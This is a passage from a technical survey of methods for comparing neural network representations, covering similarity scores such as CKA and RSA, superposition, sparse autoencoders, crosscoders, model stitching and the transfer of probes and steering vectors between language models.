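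CKA and RSA with Euclidean distances are designed to ignore rotation, so they should not be expected to detect which units perform the computation. Soft matching compares single units and might have detected this, but Bertram and colleagues didn't include it. Their result is a problem mainly for researchers who take a high RSA or CKA score as evidence that two networks have the same internal circuits.

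### Tests of the scores

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a simple check for similarity scores. They trained ten image classifiers of the same design from different random weights, then used each score to find the layer of one network most similar to a given layer of another. The correct match is the layer at the same depth. CKA found it 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4% and average CCA 1.4%. On transformers, though, all the scores they tried did reasonably well.

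They also proved that CCA, like every other score that is unchanged by all invertible linear maps, can fail to distinguish between representations. If a layer has at least as many units as there are items, and the items' activity vectors are linearly independent, such a score gives the same value whatever the layer represents. Linear predictivity has the same weakness with respect to the representation it predicts from, because a map with enough free weights can fit any data. One remedy is to fit the map on some items and test it on others.

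*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tests how well similarity scores distinguish different kinds of network. It takes 35 vision models trained on the same images and groups them by architecture and training method. For each score, it computes d′, the difference between average similarity within and across groups, divided by the typical spread. RSA reached 3.95, CKA 3.91 and soft matching 3.59, while linear predictivity separated the groups less well. This favours strict scores for identifying a model's family, but linear predictivity isn't necessarily wrong, because models from different families may contain the same linearly readable information.

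Similarity scores agree more about large differences between representations than about small ones. When Khaous and Wisniewski ranked all 27 speech representations, the rankings by RSA, CKA and Procrustes correlated at 0.94 or more. After they removed the untrained networks and the image model, which are easy to tell from the rest, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.91 between CKA and RSA across brain regions, but CKA gave relatively higher values than RSA did to one region of the visual cortex and lower values to the early visual areas. In other studies, the choice of score has changed which artificial network looks most like the brain.

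*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), the broadest comparison, puts 24 similarity scores through six tests on language, vision and graph networks. One test compared networks that differed only in their random seed, to check whether pairs with less similar representations also gave more different outputs. For the language model BERT on film reviews, the correlation was 0.48 for CKA, 0.44 for RSA and 0.02 for linear regression. For a vision network, it was 0.30, 0.12 and 0.21, respectively. Differences in accuracy were harder to predict, and CKA's correlation with them on film reviews was −0.06.

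No score did well everywhere. Across all six tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for graph networks. The best score for vision models was Jaccard similarity, a little-used relative of the mutual nearest-neighbour score. It divides the number of neighbours two systems share by the number that appear in at least one of them.

How the data is prepared can matter as much as the choice of score. The benchmark includes two versions of Procrustes that differ only in whether both representations are first scaled to the same overall size. On one graph task, similarity correlated with agreement in outputs at 0.63 with this scaling and at −0.18 without it. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that subtracting the average vector and scaling every item's vector to length 1 consistently raised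 the similarity between models.

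## Overlapping features and shared dictionaries

All of these scores are computed from raw activity, which is a poor guide to what two networks represent when they superpose the same features differently, as in the toy networks of Longon and colleagues. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) worked out how much this lowers the scores, which can be low enough that two networks with identical features look almost unrelated.

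### How overlap lowers the scores

Let z be the list of strengths of n features for one input. Let A be a matrix with a column for each feature, containing that feature's direction in a layer of m units. The activation vector is then

y = Az

which is the earlier sum of feature directions in matrix form. A second network with the same features has the same z but its own matrix.

The inner product that CKA uses for items i and j is

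yᵢ · yⱼ = (Azᵢ)ᵀ(Azⱼ) = zᵢᵀ(AᵀA)zⱼ

so the code affects the result only through the matrix G = AᵀA. Each entry of G is the dot product of two features' directions. The diagonal holds the squared lengths of the directions, and the other entries hold the overlaps.

Now let Z contain the feature strengths for all d inputs, with a column for each. The two networks' tables of inner products are ZᵀG₁Z and ZᵀG₂Z. Multiplying their matching entries and adding the results gives tr(ZᵀG₁ZZᵀG₂Z), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. Liu and colleagues assume that the features have a mean of zero, equal variance and no correlation with each other. With many inputs, ZZᵀ is then close to d times the identity matrix, and the sum becomes d² tr(G₁G₂). The d² cancels when CKA divides by the sizes of the tables, which leaves

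CKA ≈ tr(G₁G₂) / √(tr(G₁²) tr(G₂²))

RSA has the same limit if it correlates inner products instead of distances. For two networks that share all their features, both scores therefore compare only the lengths and overlaps of the directions.

The earlier network for red, green and blue stores them in two units as arrows 120 degrees apart. Suppose a second network puts red at (1, 0), green at (0, 1) and blue at (−1, 0). If only one colour appears at a time, a dot product and a ReLU recover that colour perfectly in either network. But red and blue have an overlap of −0.5 in the first network and −1 in the second, and the formula gives a similarity of 0.84 between the two networks.

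Large random codes disagree far more. Suppose the entries of both matrices are independent draws from a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Each G then has n diagonal entries close to m, and about n² other entries that scatter around zero with a mean square of m. The diagonals agree, so they contribute nm² to the numerator. The overlaps in one network have nothing to do with those in the other, so their products cancel on average, but they still add n²m to the denominator. The expected score is roughly

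nm² / (nm² + n²m) = m / (m + n)

For 1,000 shared features in 100 units, this ratio is 10 million divided by 110 million, or about 0.09. Linear predictivity is similarly low, because 100 random mixtures of 1,000 features predict only about 10% of the variance in 100 other mixtures of the same features.

The scores can even rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. If two networks each have m units and n features, and share a fraction u of those features, the same estimate gives u × m/(m + n). Two networks with 300 units each that share 70% of their 1,000 features would score 0.16, while the pair with 100 units that shares all its features scores 0.09. Liu and colleagues call this rank inversion. They also found it in simulations where they kept one network's size fixed and varied the other's.

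Mixing features within units also lowers scores that match single units. Longon and colleagues consider a unit that represents one feature and a unit in another network that mixes this feature equally with two others. The two units have a correlation of 1/√3, or about 0.58, and for a mixture of n features the correlation is 1/√n. If both networks mix features in pairs, but one groups them as (1, 2), (3, 4) and the other as (2, 3), (4, 5), even the best matches correlate at only 0.5.

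The features may still be fully recoverable. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, requires that at most k features be active at once, with k much smaller than n, and that the matrix A roughly preserve the distances between such sparse lists. Random matrices very probably do so if m is at least on the order of k ln(n/k). With 1,000 features and 10 active at a time, k ln(n/k) is about 46, so 100 units may well be enough, although the exact constant is unknown. The required number of units grows more slowly with k than in the bound of Garg and colleagues, who allowed features to be read out only by weighted sums.

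The score of 0.09 is close to a worst case, because it was calculated on the assumption that the two codes are independent. Networks with similar training may arrange their features in similar ways. Liu and colleagues also point out that some cells in the visual system, such as those that respond to faces, have much the same tuning across individuals and species. Real features also tend to occur together, and the derivation does not account for this.

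### Unpacking the features

If overlap hides the shared features, one can try to separate them before comparing networks. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activation vectors of a larger one. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give its standard form. An encoder turns the activation vector y into a much longer list of feature strengths, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

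f = σ(W_enc y + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here σ is a nonlinearity that sets most of the strengths to zero and allows no negative ones. Training minimizes

‖y − ŷ‖² + α L(f)

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt vector. In the second, L(f) is often the sum of the strengths, so the term penalizes large total activity. TopK autoencoders instead keep only the k largest strengths and need no such penalty. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more features than others. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and together the columns form the dictionary.

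In simulations, this restores much of the lost similarity. Liu and colleagues first trained autoencoders with the true features as targets. Similarity between one network's recovered features and the other's activity stayed near 1 as long as the layer had enough units for recovery. Autoencoders trained on the activity alone gave somewhat lower similarity, but still far higher than comparing raw activations.

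Longon and colleagues compared pairs of toy networks with 64 features. Replacing the units with autoencoder features raised the soft-matching score for pairs with 16 or 32 units and lowered it for pairs with 8, probably because the smallest networks had few features in common. They then trained pairs of image classifiers from different random weights. In a vision transformer, the score rose in both layers they tested. In ResNet50, it rose in a late layer but fell in an intermediate one, where there may have been less superposition to undo. When they used linear regression instead of soft matching and replaced the activity of both networks with autoencoder features, most scores fell. They suggest this happened because the errors of the two autoencoders add up.

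A dictionary might also raise scores because it is larger and sparser than the layer it describes. Longon and colleagues therefore used autoencoders with random weights as a control, and only the increase beyond that control can count as evidence of shared features. Liu and colleagues found that, for most pairs of layers in the vision models DINO and CLIP, one model's activity was easier to predict from the other's autoencoder features than from the other's raw activity. This result is harder to interpret because they trained the two autoencoders jointly, with a loss that required each model's features to reconstruct the other's activity, and this training produced some of the gain.

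Features that are easy to describe aren't conclusive evidence either. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and still obtained features with plausible automatically generated explanations.

### Different seeds, different features

A more basic worry is that the dictionary might depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. To test this, Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same layer, with the same data in the same order (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025). The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they matched features between the two dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one pairing. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they matched by encoder weights or decoder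 weights, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Autoencoders trained on a layer of the small language model Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their roughly 33,000 features. For Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 features shared 30%. Even with nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in an average autoencoder's dictionary appeared in none of the others. Many of these features were easy to interpret, so any single dictionary misses some meaningful ones. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their features, and autoencoders with a ReLU and a penalty on total activation strength shared more than TopK ones.

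Most of the features failed to match even though there was only one network, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to compare two networks by matching their dictionaries. A cosine between directions in different bases means little, so researchers comparing two networks match features by how strongly their activity correlates on the same inputs.

More training data makes features more reproducible, but only up to a point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for the language model Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). An autoencoder trained on only 5 million tokens reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features strictly matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence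 that the features are reproducible.

They also proved that the dictionaries must eventually agree if both runs have enough data and reach the minimum of the same loss, and only one set of features achieves that minimum. If several sets of features do equally well, more data can't help.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. The average was about 75%, higher than in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, which used larger dictionaries and a stricter criterion. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between.

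The directions of the unstable features still covered much the same region of activation space in every run. A plane has no preferred pair of axes, so two dictionaries can describe the same plane with different directions. A concept that a network represents as a circle, like the days of the week, could cause this disagreement.

The unstable features were also active less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and they often responded to fragments of words. Removing stable features worsened GPT-2's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

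But the very top of the ranking can show the opposite pattern. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked GPT-2's features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each one. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

They traced this to massive activations, a few extremely large values that many language models produce. In the middle layers of the models they tested, these cause 70–99.9% of the variance to lie along a single direction. Suppose that direction is (1, 0) and the autoencoder has to rebuild the vector (12, 0). It can use one feature along (1, 0) with a strength of 12, or two features along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) with a strength of 10 each. Both solutions are exact, and so are many other pairs, so different seeds can lead to different solutions.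 Removing the second feature of the pair leaves (6, 8), which adds a large error in the second coordinate, where the value was zero before, and so makes the removed feature look important.

TopK limits only the number of active features, so when the limit allows more than one, it does not favor the single feature. A penalty on total strength does, because 12 is less than 20. When Delisle and Tan added a small penalty of this kind for GPT-2, the average share of the top 50 features that reappeared in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. They also tried removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards, which raised the share in the affected models from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

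The dominant direction also inflates explained variance, the usual measure of an autoencoder's quality. The autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside that direction. Even after the correction, only 44–68% of all features reappeared in another run. Massive activations therefore explain why the top features were so unstable, but not most of the instability across all features.

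### One dictionary for several networks

Instead of matching dictionaries afterwards, one can train a single dictionary on several networks. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder for this purpose in 2024. Researchers also use crosscoders on several layers of one model, to find features that persist from layer to layer, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes. With two models, training works as follows:

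1. Both models process the same text, and each provides an activation vector for the same passage. If they split text into different tokens, the passage has to end where both have a token boundary.
2. Each model has its own encoder, which turns its vector into one number for every feature in the dictionary. The crosscoder averages the two lists.
3. A nonlinearity such as BatchTopK sets all but the strongest numbers to zero.
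4. Each model has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's vector from the shared list.

Feature i thus has one strength fᵢ but two directions, aᵢ in the first model and bᵢ in the second. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, write the original loss as

‖y₁ − ŷ₁‖² + ‖y₂ − ŷ₂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖)

After training, the lengths of the two directions indicate which model uses the feature. The relative decoder norm is

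Rᵢ = ‖aᵢ‖ / (‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖)

It is about 0.5 for a shared feature, close to 1 for a feature that only the first model uses, and close to 0 for a feature that only the second model uses.

The penalty in this loss can make a shared feature look exclusive. Suppose both models represent a concept with directions of length 1 and the same strength f. One shared feature adds a penalty of f × (1 + 1) = 2f. Two separate features, one for each model, add f + f = 2f. Because the loss is the same either way, the crosscoder may report two exclusive features where the models share one. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) calls a form of this problem latent decoupling and recommends BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features. One shared feature takes up less of that limit than two separate ones.

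The two reconstruction terms create a bias in the other direction. A feature that helps rebuild both models' vectors lowers two errors at once, so training tends to fill the dictionary with shared features. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, saw this when they compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. Even among the 500 features most biased towards each model, none belonged entirely to that model. The average relative decoder norm was 0.89 for the Llama group and 0.17 for the Qwen group.

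To fix this, they reserved part of the dictionary for each model and prevented the other model's decoder from using it. In synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this version found more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder but also produced more false positives. On Llama and Qwen, both versions explained 82% of the variance.

The part of the dictionary reserved for Qwen contained a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Steering Qwen by adding this feature's direction to its activations made it repeat party positions on the Tiananmen Square protests, and subtracting the direction made its answer more truthful. Llama's part contained a feature for American exceptionalism. A comparison of GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model found an unexpected feature that controls whether GPT-OSS refuses requests for copyrighted text.

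To check that a feature was exclusive, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a linear map between the models without using the crosscoder. They translated the feature's direction into the other model, steered both models and used a third model, Claude, to compare the effects. All the features just described received the maximum exclusivity score. But most of the features in the reserved parts didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and the American exceptionalism feature didn't appear with every seed. A feature can also be exclusive to one model when both models have the underlying concept. Llama presumably represents the party's positions, even though it has no matching direction for agreeing with them.

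The bias towards shared features is most harmful when two models differ only slightly, as after fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow topic. A small change hardly affects the reconstruction error, so a crosscoder may leave the change out. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) added a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations and allowed only the non-shared features to explain it. In ten fine-tuned models, this method found features that could produce or suppress the trained behaviour. Subtracting activations makes sense here because a fine-tuned model largely keeps the original's basis. It wouldn't work for two models trained separately.

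Chaudhari and colleagues encountered this difference between bases when they compared two small language models they had trained from scratch, an ordinary one and a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Their crosscoder found 18,940 features shared by both models, 3,226 specific to the ordinary model and 910 specific to the mixture of experts. These counts need caution because the crosscoder required some features to have the same direction in both models, which makes their relative decoder norm exactly 0.5. Chaudhari and colleagues also took low cosine similarity between other features' directions in the two models as a sign that an ordinary crosscoder overestimates sharing, but a shared feature can have unrelated directions in separately trained models.

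Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a single dictionary of 6,144 features on three vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer (ViT). At each training step, an encoder turns the activity of one randomly chosen model into a list of features, which is used to reconstruct the activity of all three. More than 1,000 features were active about equally often in every model, and features that tended to be active in all three at once also contributed more to the reconstruction. The training loss encourages this because it favors features that help reconstruct every model. Some features were nearly exclusive to DINOv2, including several for perspective and depth.

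They then matched the shared dictionary to one trained separately on each model. The share of features with a cosine similarity above 0.5 was 23% for SigLIP, 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for the ViT, while random directions with the same mean and variance produced no matches. The overlap is therefore real, but most of the shared features don't appear in the separate dictionaries. Separate training may miss some of them. Dictionaries also vary so much between seeds that part of the mismatch would probably occur even without joint training.

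A dictionary that needs every model to be present is also impractical to use. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained a shared dictionary for four language models with about a billion weights each, from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. All the models contribute to the choice of features for a passage, and their contributions are scaled to the same size so that a model with large activations can't dominate. In half of the training steps, the choice depends on only one randomly selected model, which prepares the dictionary for use with a single model. Each model's decoder is also trained to reconstruct that model's activity from the other models' feature strengths.

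They compared SharedSAE with separate autoencoders and with three earlier kinds of shared dictionary: universal sparse autoencoders, crosscoders and SPARC (by Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues). The table gives the share of variance explained when SharedSAE and SPARC had to select features from one model alone.

| Dictionary | Average of four models | Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate autoencoders | 0.831 | 0.868 |
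| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.821 |
| Universal sparse autoencoder | 0.760 | 0.787 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.251 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.233 |

SharedSAE kept 96.6% of the variance that the separate autoencoders explained. For the same passage, all four models selected an average of 59 of the same features out of 128, even though each selected features independently. Feature strengths correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as they did with separate autoencoders matched after training.

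Training pushes the models towards this agreement, so Ognev and colleagues also added models after freezing the dictionary. Each new model gets its own encoder and decoder, while the original models and their features stay the same. For Qwen3.5-2B, which has a different architecture, this method explained 97% as much variance as the model's own separate autoencoder. Good reconstruction was expected because the new encoder and decoder could adapt. The correlations are better evidence that the features were shared. The median correlation between Qwen3.5 and the original models was 0.784, almost the same as among the original models. The method has been tested only on small models and mostly on English text.

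Models that agree about when a feature is active may still use it differently. Ognev and colleagues scored each feature by its effect on a model's output and compared these scores between models. The average correlation was 0.48.

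## Maps between networks that are fitted on paired examples

Training a shared dictionary takes a lot of compute. Fitting a single matrix that turns one network's activation vectors into another's takes much less. This requires paired examples, which are inputs on which the researcher has recorded both networks' activation vectors.

### Least squares, ridge regression and Procrustes

Two pairs are enough to match networks A and B from the earlier table. For the inputs (5, 0) and (0, 10), A's hidden vectors are (10, 0) and (0, 10), and B's are (6, 8) and (−8, 6). The only matrix that turns A's two vectors into B's is the rotation built into B. For the input (5, 5), which was not used in the fit, the same matrix turns A's vector (10, 5) into B's vector (2, 11).

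For separately trained networks, researchers use many pairs and minimize the error. As before, X and Y are the two networks' tables of activities, with a row for each item and each unit's average subtracted. Least squares chooses the matrix W that minimizes ‖XW − Y‖², which is

W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

If there are more units than examples, XᵀX has no inverse. Many matrices then fit the examples perfectly, and most of them fail on new inputs. Ridge regression avoids this by adding a penalty λ‖W‖² for large entries:

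W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

where I is the identity matrix. Researchers usually choose λ by testing the map on pairs they left out of the fit.

The Procrustes solution allows only a rotation or reflection Q. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation:

XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, Q = UVᵀ

In the expansion of ‖XQ − Y‖², only the term −2 tr(QᵀXᵀY) depends on Q, so the best Q maximizes tr(QᵀXᵀY). This trace equals tr(ΣVᵀQᵀU), the sum of the stretch factors in Σ, each multiplied by a diagonal entry of the orthogonal matrix VᵀQᵀU. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the trace is largest when VᵀQᵀU is the identity, which gives Q = UVᵀ.

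The four animals show how the methods differ. The stretched network multiplies the age unit by 4 and leaves the species unit alone. Each method finds a map that only rescales the two units:

| Method | Factor for species | Factor for age |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1 | 4 |
| Ridge, λ = 4 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Ridge, λ = 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Procrustes | 1 | 1 |

Least squares recovers the stretch. A small ridge penalty shrinks the factor for age more than the factor for species, because age varies less in the original network. A very large penalty treats both units alike, as Procrustes does, apart from the overall scale. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, point out that, in general, a heavy penalty pulls the ridge map towards a multiple of XᵀY, the matrix from which Procrustes takes its rotation.

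A more flexible map always fits the examples at least as well as a less flexible one. Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. In every pair, an affine map (a general linear map plus a constant shift) left less error than a rotation with rescaling, which left less error than a rotation alone. But a good fit by a rotation is stronger evidence that the two networks share their geometry than a good fit by an affine map.

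### Anchors instead of a map

Moschella and colleagues proposed in 2022 to avoid fitting a map altogether. In their relative representations, a fixed set of anchor items a₁, …, a_k serves as a common frame of reference, and each item x is described by its similarity to them:

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, a_k))

where each name stands for the item's activation vector in the network concerned. Suppose the anchors are the inputs (5, 0) and (0, 10). In network A, the vector for (5, 5) has cosines of 0.89 and 0.45 with the two anchors. In network B all the vectors are different, but the cosines are again 0.89 and 0.45. Later layers trained on the relative representations of one network can therefore read those of another.

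The anchors are still paired examples, because both networks must process them. The method also assumes that the networks differ by little more than a rotation and a change of scale. In the version of A whose second unit is amplified 100 times, the same cosines are 0.02 and nearly 1.

### Stitching

A map can be accurate on average and still lose something the second network needs. Stitching tests this by running the second network on the translated activity. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced it in 2015, and the usual procedure is as follows:

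1. Choose a layer in each of two trained networks. Keep the early layers of one, called the sender, and the late layers of the other, called the receiver.
2. Insert a small trainable layer between them, normally an affine map. For image networks this is often a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same matrix at every position in the image.
3. Freeze the sender and receiver and train only the inserted layer.
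4. Measure the combined network's accuracy on new inputs and compare it with the receiver's own.

In the earlier example, the known rotation that carries A's hidden activity into B serves as the inserted layer of a stitch and needs no training.

In step 3, the inserted layer can be trained so that the combined network produces the correct labels or the receiver's usual outputs. It can also be trained to reproduce the receiver's usual activity at the point where the networks join, which is called direct matching. Early work by Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak compared networks of the same design that differed in their random seed or training. In *Model Stitching* (2022), Hernandez and colleagues extended the method to layers of different shapes. They found that even a late layer of one network could feed a much earlier layer of another with high accuracy. This would be surprising if a working stitch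 meant that the two layers did the same job.

Theory supports inferring that two networks can be stitched together successfully if their representations are similar. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, a family of similarity scores that includes CKA, can bound a stitched network's error on new data. The dispute is about whether a successful stitch shows that the representations share content.

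### Stitches between unrelated networks

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested the reverse inference on networks whose content they could control. They trained one network to name handwritten digits on backgrounds whose colours varied at random, and another to name the background colour while the digits varied at random. They then stitched the colour network into the digit network, using images in which each digit always appeared on the same background colour. At every layer they tried, the stitched network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

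To rule out the possibility that the colour network had passed on information about shape that it didn't use itself, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour and stitched it into a network trained on grey digits, again using only plain patches. Accuracy was 100% at every layer, compared with 99% for the receiver on its own digits. They then replaced the sender with ten random vectors, one per class, each surrounded by a cluster of noisy copies. These also stitched perfectly. In a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, such clusters reached 97% accuracy when inserted before the third block of layers and 100% when inserted later, compared with the classifier's 76% on real photographs.

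Linear algebra explains most of this. If ten cluster centres are linearly independent, a linear map can send each of them to any target, and the training labels determine which target. Smith and colleagues stitched a network to itself with shifted labels, so that a picture of a 7 came out as an 8. When they spread the noise more widely around each centre, accuracy fell, as expected under this explanation. So a working stitch may show only that both networks sort their inputs into well-separated groups. A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because training may have missed a good map.

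Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found that the problem doesn't depend on training with labels. Aiming for the receiver's outputs or its activity also made networks with different cues look similar, at least in deep layers. They proposed a test that takes into account which differences between inputs the sender ignores:

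1. Start with an image of random noise and adjust it until the sender's activity at the chosen layer is almost the same as for a real photograph.
2. Show this artificial image to the receiver on its own, and record its output or activity.
3. Train the inserted layer to reproduce that response from the sender's activity.
4. Test the stitched network on ordinary photographs.

The inserted layer learns a useful map if the receiver relies on the same properties as the sender, because the receiver then responds to the artificial image much as it does to the photograph. Otherwise, its response to the artificial image does not predict its response to the photograph.

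In one experiment, the receiver was an ordinary image classifier, and one of the senders had learned from pictures in which a few coloured pixels revealed the class. Under the new test, the similarity between these two networks quickly fell to chance level, while networks that differed only in their random seed remained much more similar. The test also reduced a related fault, in which the inserted layer uses a clue that neither network had learned to use. It has been tried only on image classifiers, and Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent measure of true similarity to check it against.

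The result of stitching can also depend on which network sends and which receives. Almudévar and Ortega proved that if the receiver's late layers make the best possible use of their input, a perfect stitch exists exactly when the sender's layer contains all the task information that the receiver's layer contains. The sender's layer may contain much more. They therefore train a stitch in each direction, divide each stitched accuracy by the receiver's own accuracy, and use the lower ratio as the score. In their experiments, the two directions often gave similar results, but many pairs of layers stitched far better one way than the other.

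Requiring stitching to work in both directions doesn't resolve Smith and colleagues' objection, because they also stitched the digit network into the colour network successfully at some layers. When each digit always has the same colour, colour and shape carry the same information about the label, so the networks are similar for that task by Almudévar and Ortega's definition. The difference between the networks appears only on a task that separates colour from shape. Stitching results therefore depend heavily on the choice of test images.

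### Moving a single direction

Researchers often want to transfer only one direction in activation space. It may be the direction a probe reads, or a steering vector that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour. The same vector can serve as either, but the two uses require different maps.

Suppose that h_A and h_B are the activation vectors of two models for the same input, written as columns, and that

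h_B ≈ Mh_A + b and h_A ≈ Nh_B + c

where M is the forward map, N is the reverse map, and b and c are constant shifts. Steering model A replaces h_A by h_A + δ. In B, the corresponding change is

M(h_A + δ) + b − (Mh_A + b) = Mδ

so a steering vector moves by the forward map, and the shift cancels. A probe w works differently, because it computes a score w · h_A. To compute the same score from B's activity, one first has to translate that activity back:

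w · h_A ≈ w · (Nh_B + c) = (Nᵀw) · h_B + constant

A probe therefore moves by the transpose of the reverse map.

The animals make the difference concrete. In the original network a puppy is (−2, −1) and a cat is (2, 1), so adding (4, 2) turns the puppy into a cat. The same vector used as a probe gives scores of 10 for the cat, 6 for the kitten, −6 for the dog and −10 for the puppy. In the stretched network, where age is four times as large, the two uses require different vectors:

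| Vector in the stretched network | Added to the puppy, (−2, −4) | Scores for cat, kitten, dog, puppy |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 8), from the forward map | (2, 4), the cat | 40, −24, 24, −40 |
| (4, 0.5), from the transpose of the reverse map | (2, −3.5), almost the kitten | 10, 6, −6, −10 |

The forward map M gives the right steering vector but a bad probe, which ranks the dog above the kitten. The transpose of the reverse map, Nᵀ, gives a probe that preserves every score, but steering with the same vector hardly changes the animal's age. If M is a rotation, its inverse equals its transpose, so N = Mᵀ and Nᵀ = M, and one vector works for both steering and probing.

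### Transfers between language models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used both rules on pairs of models from the same family, such as GPT-2 small and medium. They trained a forward and a reverse affine map together, with a penalty that made each nearly undo the other. When the early layers of GPT-2 small fed into the late layers of GPT-2 medium, the stitched model had a prediction loss of 3.08 (lower is better), about the same as GPT-2 small alone (3.07) and worse than GPT-2 medium alone (2.77). Stitching the 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2 into the 9-billion-weight version in the same way gave a loss of 3.28, clearly worse than either model alone.

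Chen and colleagues also transferred whole sparse autoencoders. They transferred the encoder's directions, which detect features, in the same way as probes, and the decoder's directions in the same way as steering vectors. The transferred autoencoders reconstructed the larger model's activity less well than ones trained on it, but using them as a starting point for further training cut the computation needed to reach high accuracy by 30–50% in one pair of models.

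Probes for simple categories transferred with little loss between two small Pythia models. Steering vectors transferred less consistently when Chen and colleagues took vectors that make Gemma reply in a particular language and moved them between two sizes of the model. For some languages the transferred vector worked about as well as the receiving model's own, and for others it had almost no effect. Features for sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred more consistently than features for specific meanings.

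Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, reported similar success in steering large models with vectors from small ones. For example, they used a vector from the smaller Gemma to make the larger one turn a passage about religion into one about a dog-catcher. They suggest that models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) learn the same large set of features, and that each model's activations are a linear projection of this set. If both models activate the same features equally strongly, there is an affine map between their activations. The map can be exact only if the source model's projection keeps everything that the target's projection uses, which is a strong requirement when the source is smaller.

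Even within one model, the best probe may be a poor steering vector. Suppose one unit's activity depends on both a statement's truth and its topic, while a second unit's activity depends only on the topic. A good probe subtracts the second unit's activity from the first's to cancel the effect of topic. Adding the probe's direction to the activations would also change the second unit, which has nothing to do with truth. The average difference in activations between true and false statements involves only the first unit, so it is the natural steering vector.

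Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied this in versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 8 to 12 billion weights. They considered a range of directions

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations of two classes, such as true and false answers, and Σ describes how activations vary within each class. A small λ corrects strongly for this variation, and a very large one gives the plain difference Δμ. To compare directions fairly, they adjusted the strength of steering so that each changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering directions lay closer to Δμ than the best probes did.

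Sadeghi and Becker then fitted ridge maps between the models on neutral text, with no labels for truth or sentiment. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the receiving model's above-chance performance. In 11 of 12 comparisons, transferred steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than probes did. This suggests that models are more alike in how they detect a concept than in how they act on it, but the evidence is weak because nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by criteria they had fixed in advance. The two shares also measure different things, since one is based on how well a probe ranks examples and the other on a change in behaviour.

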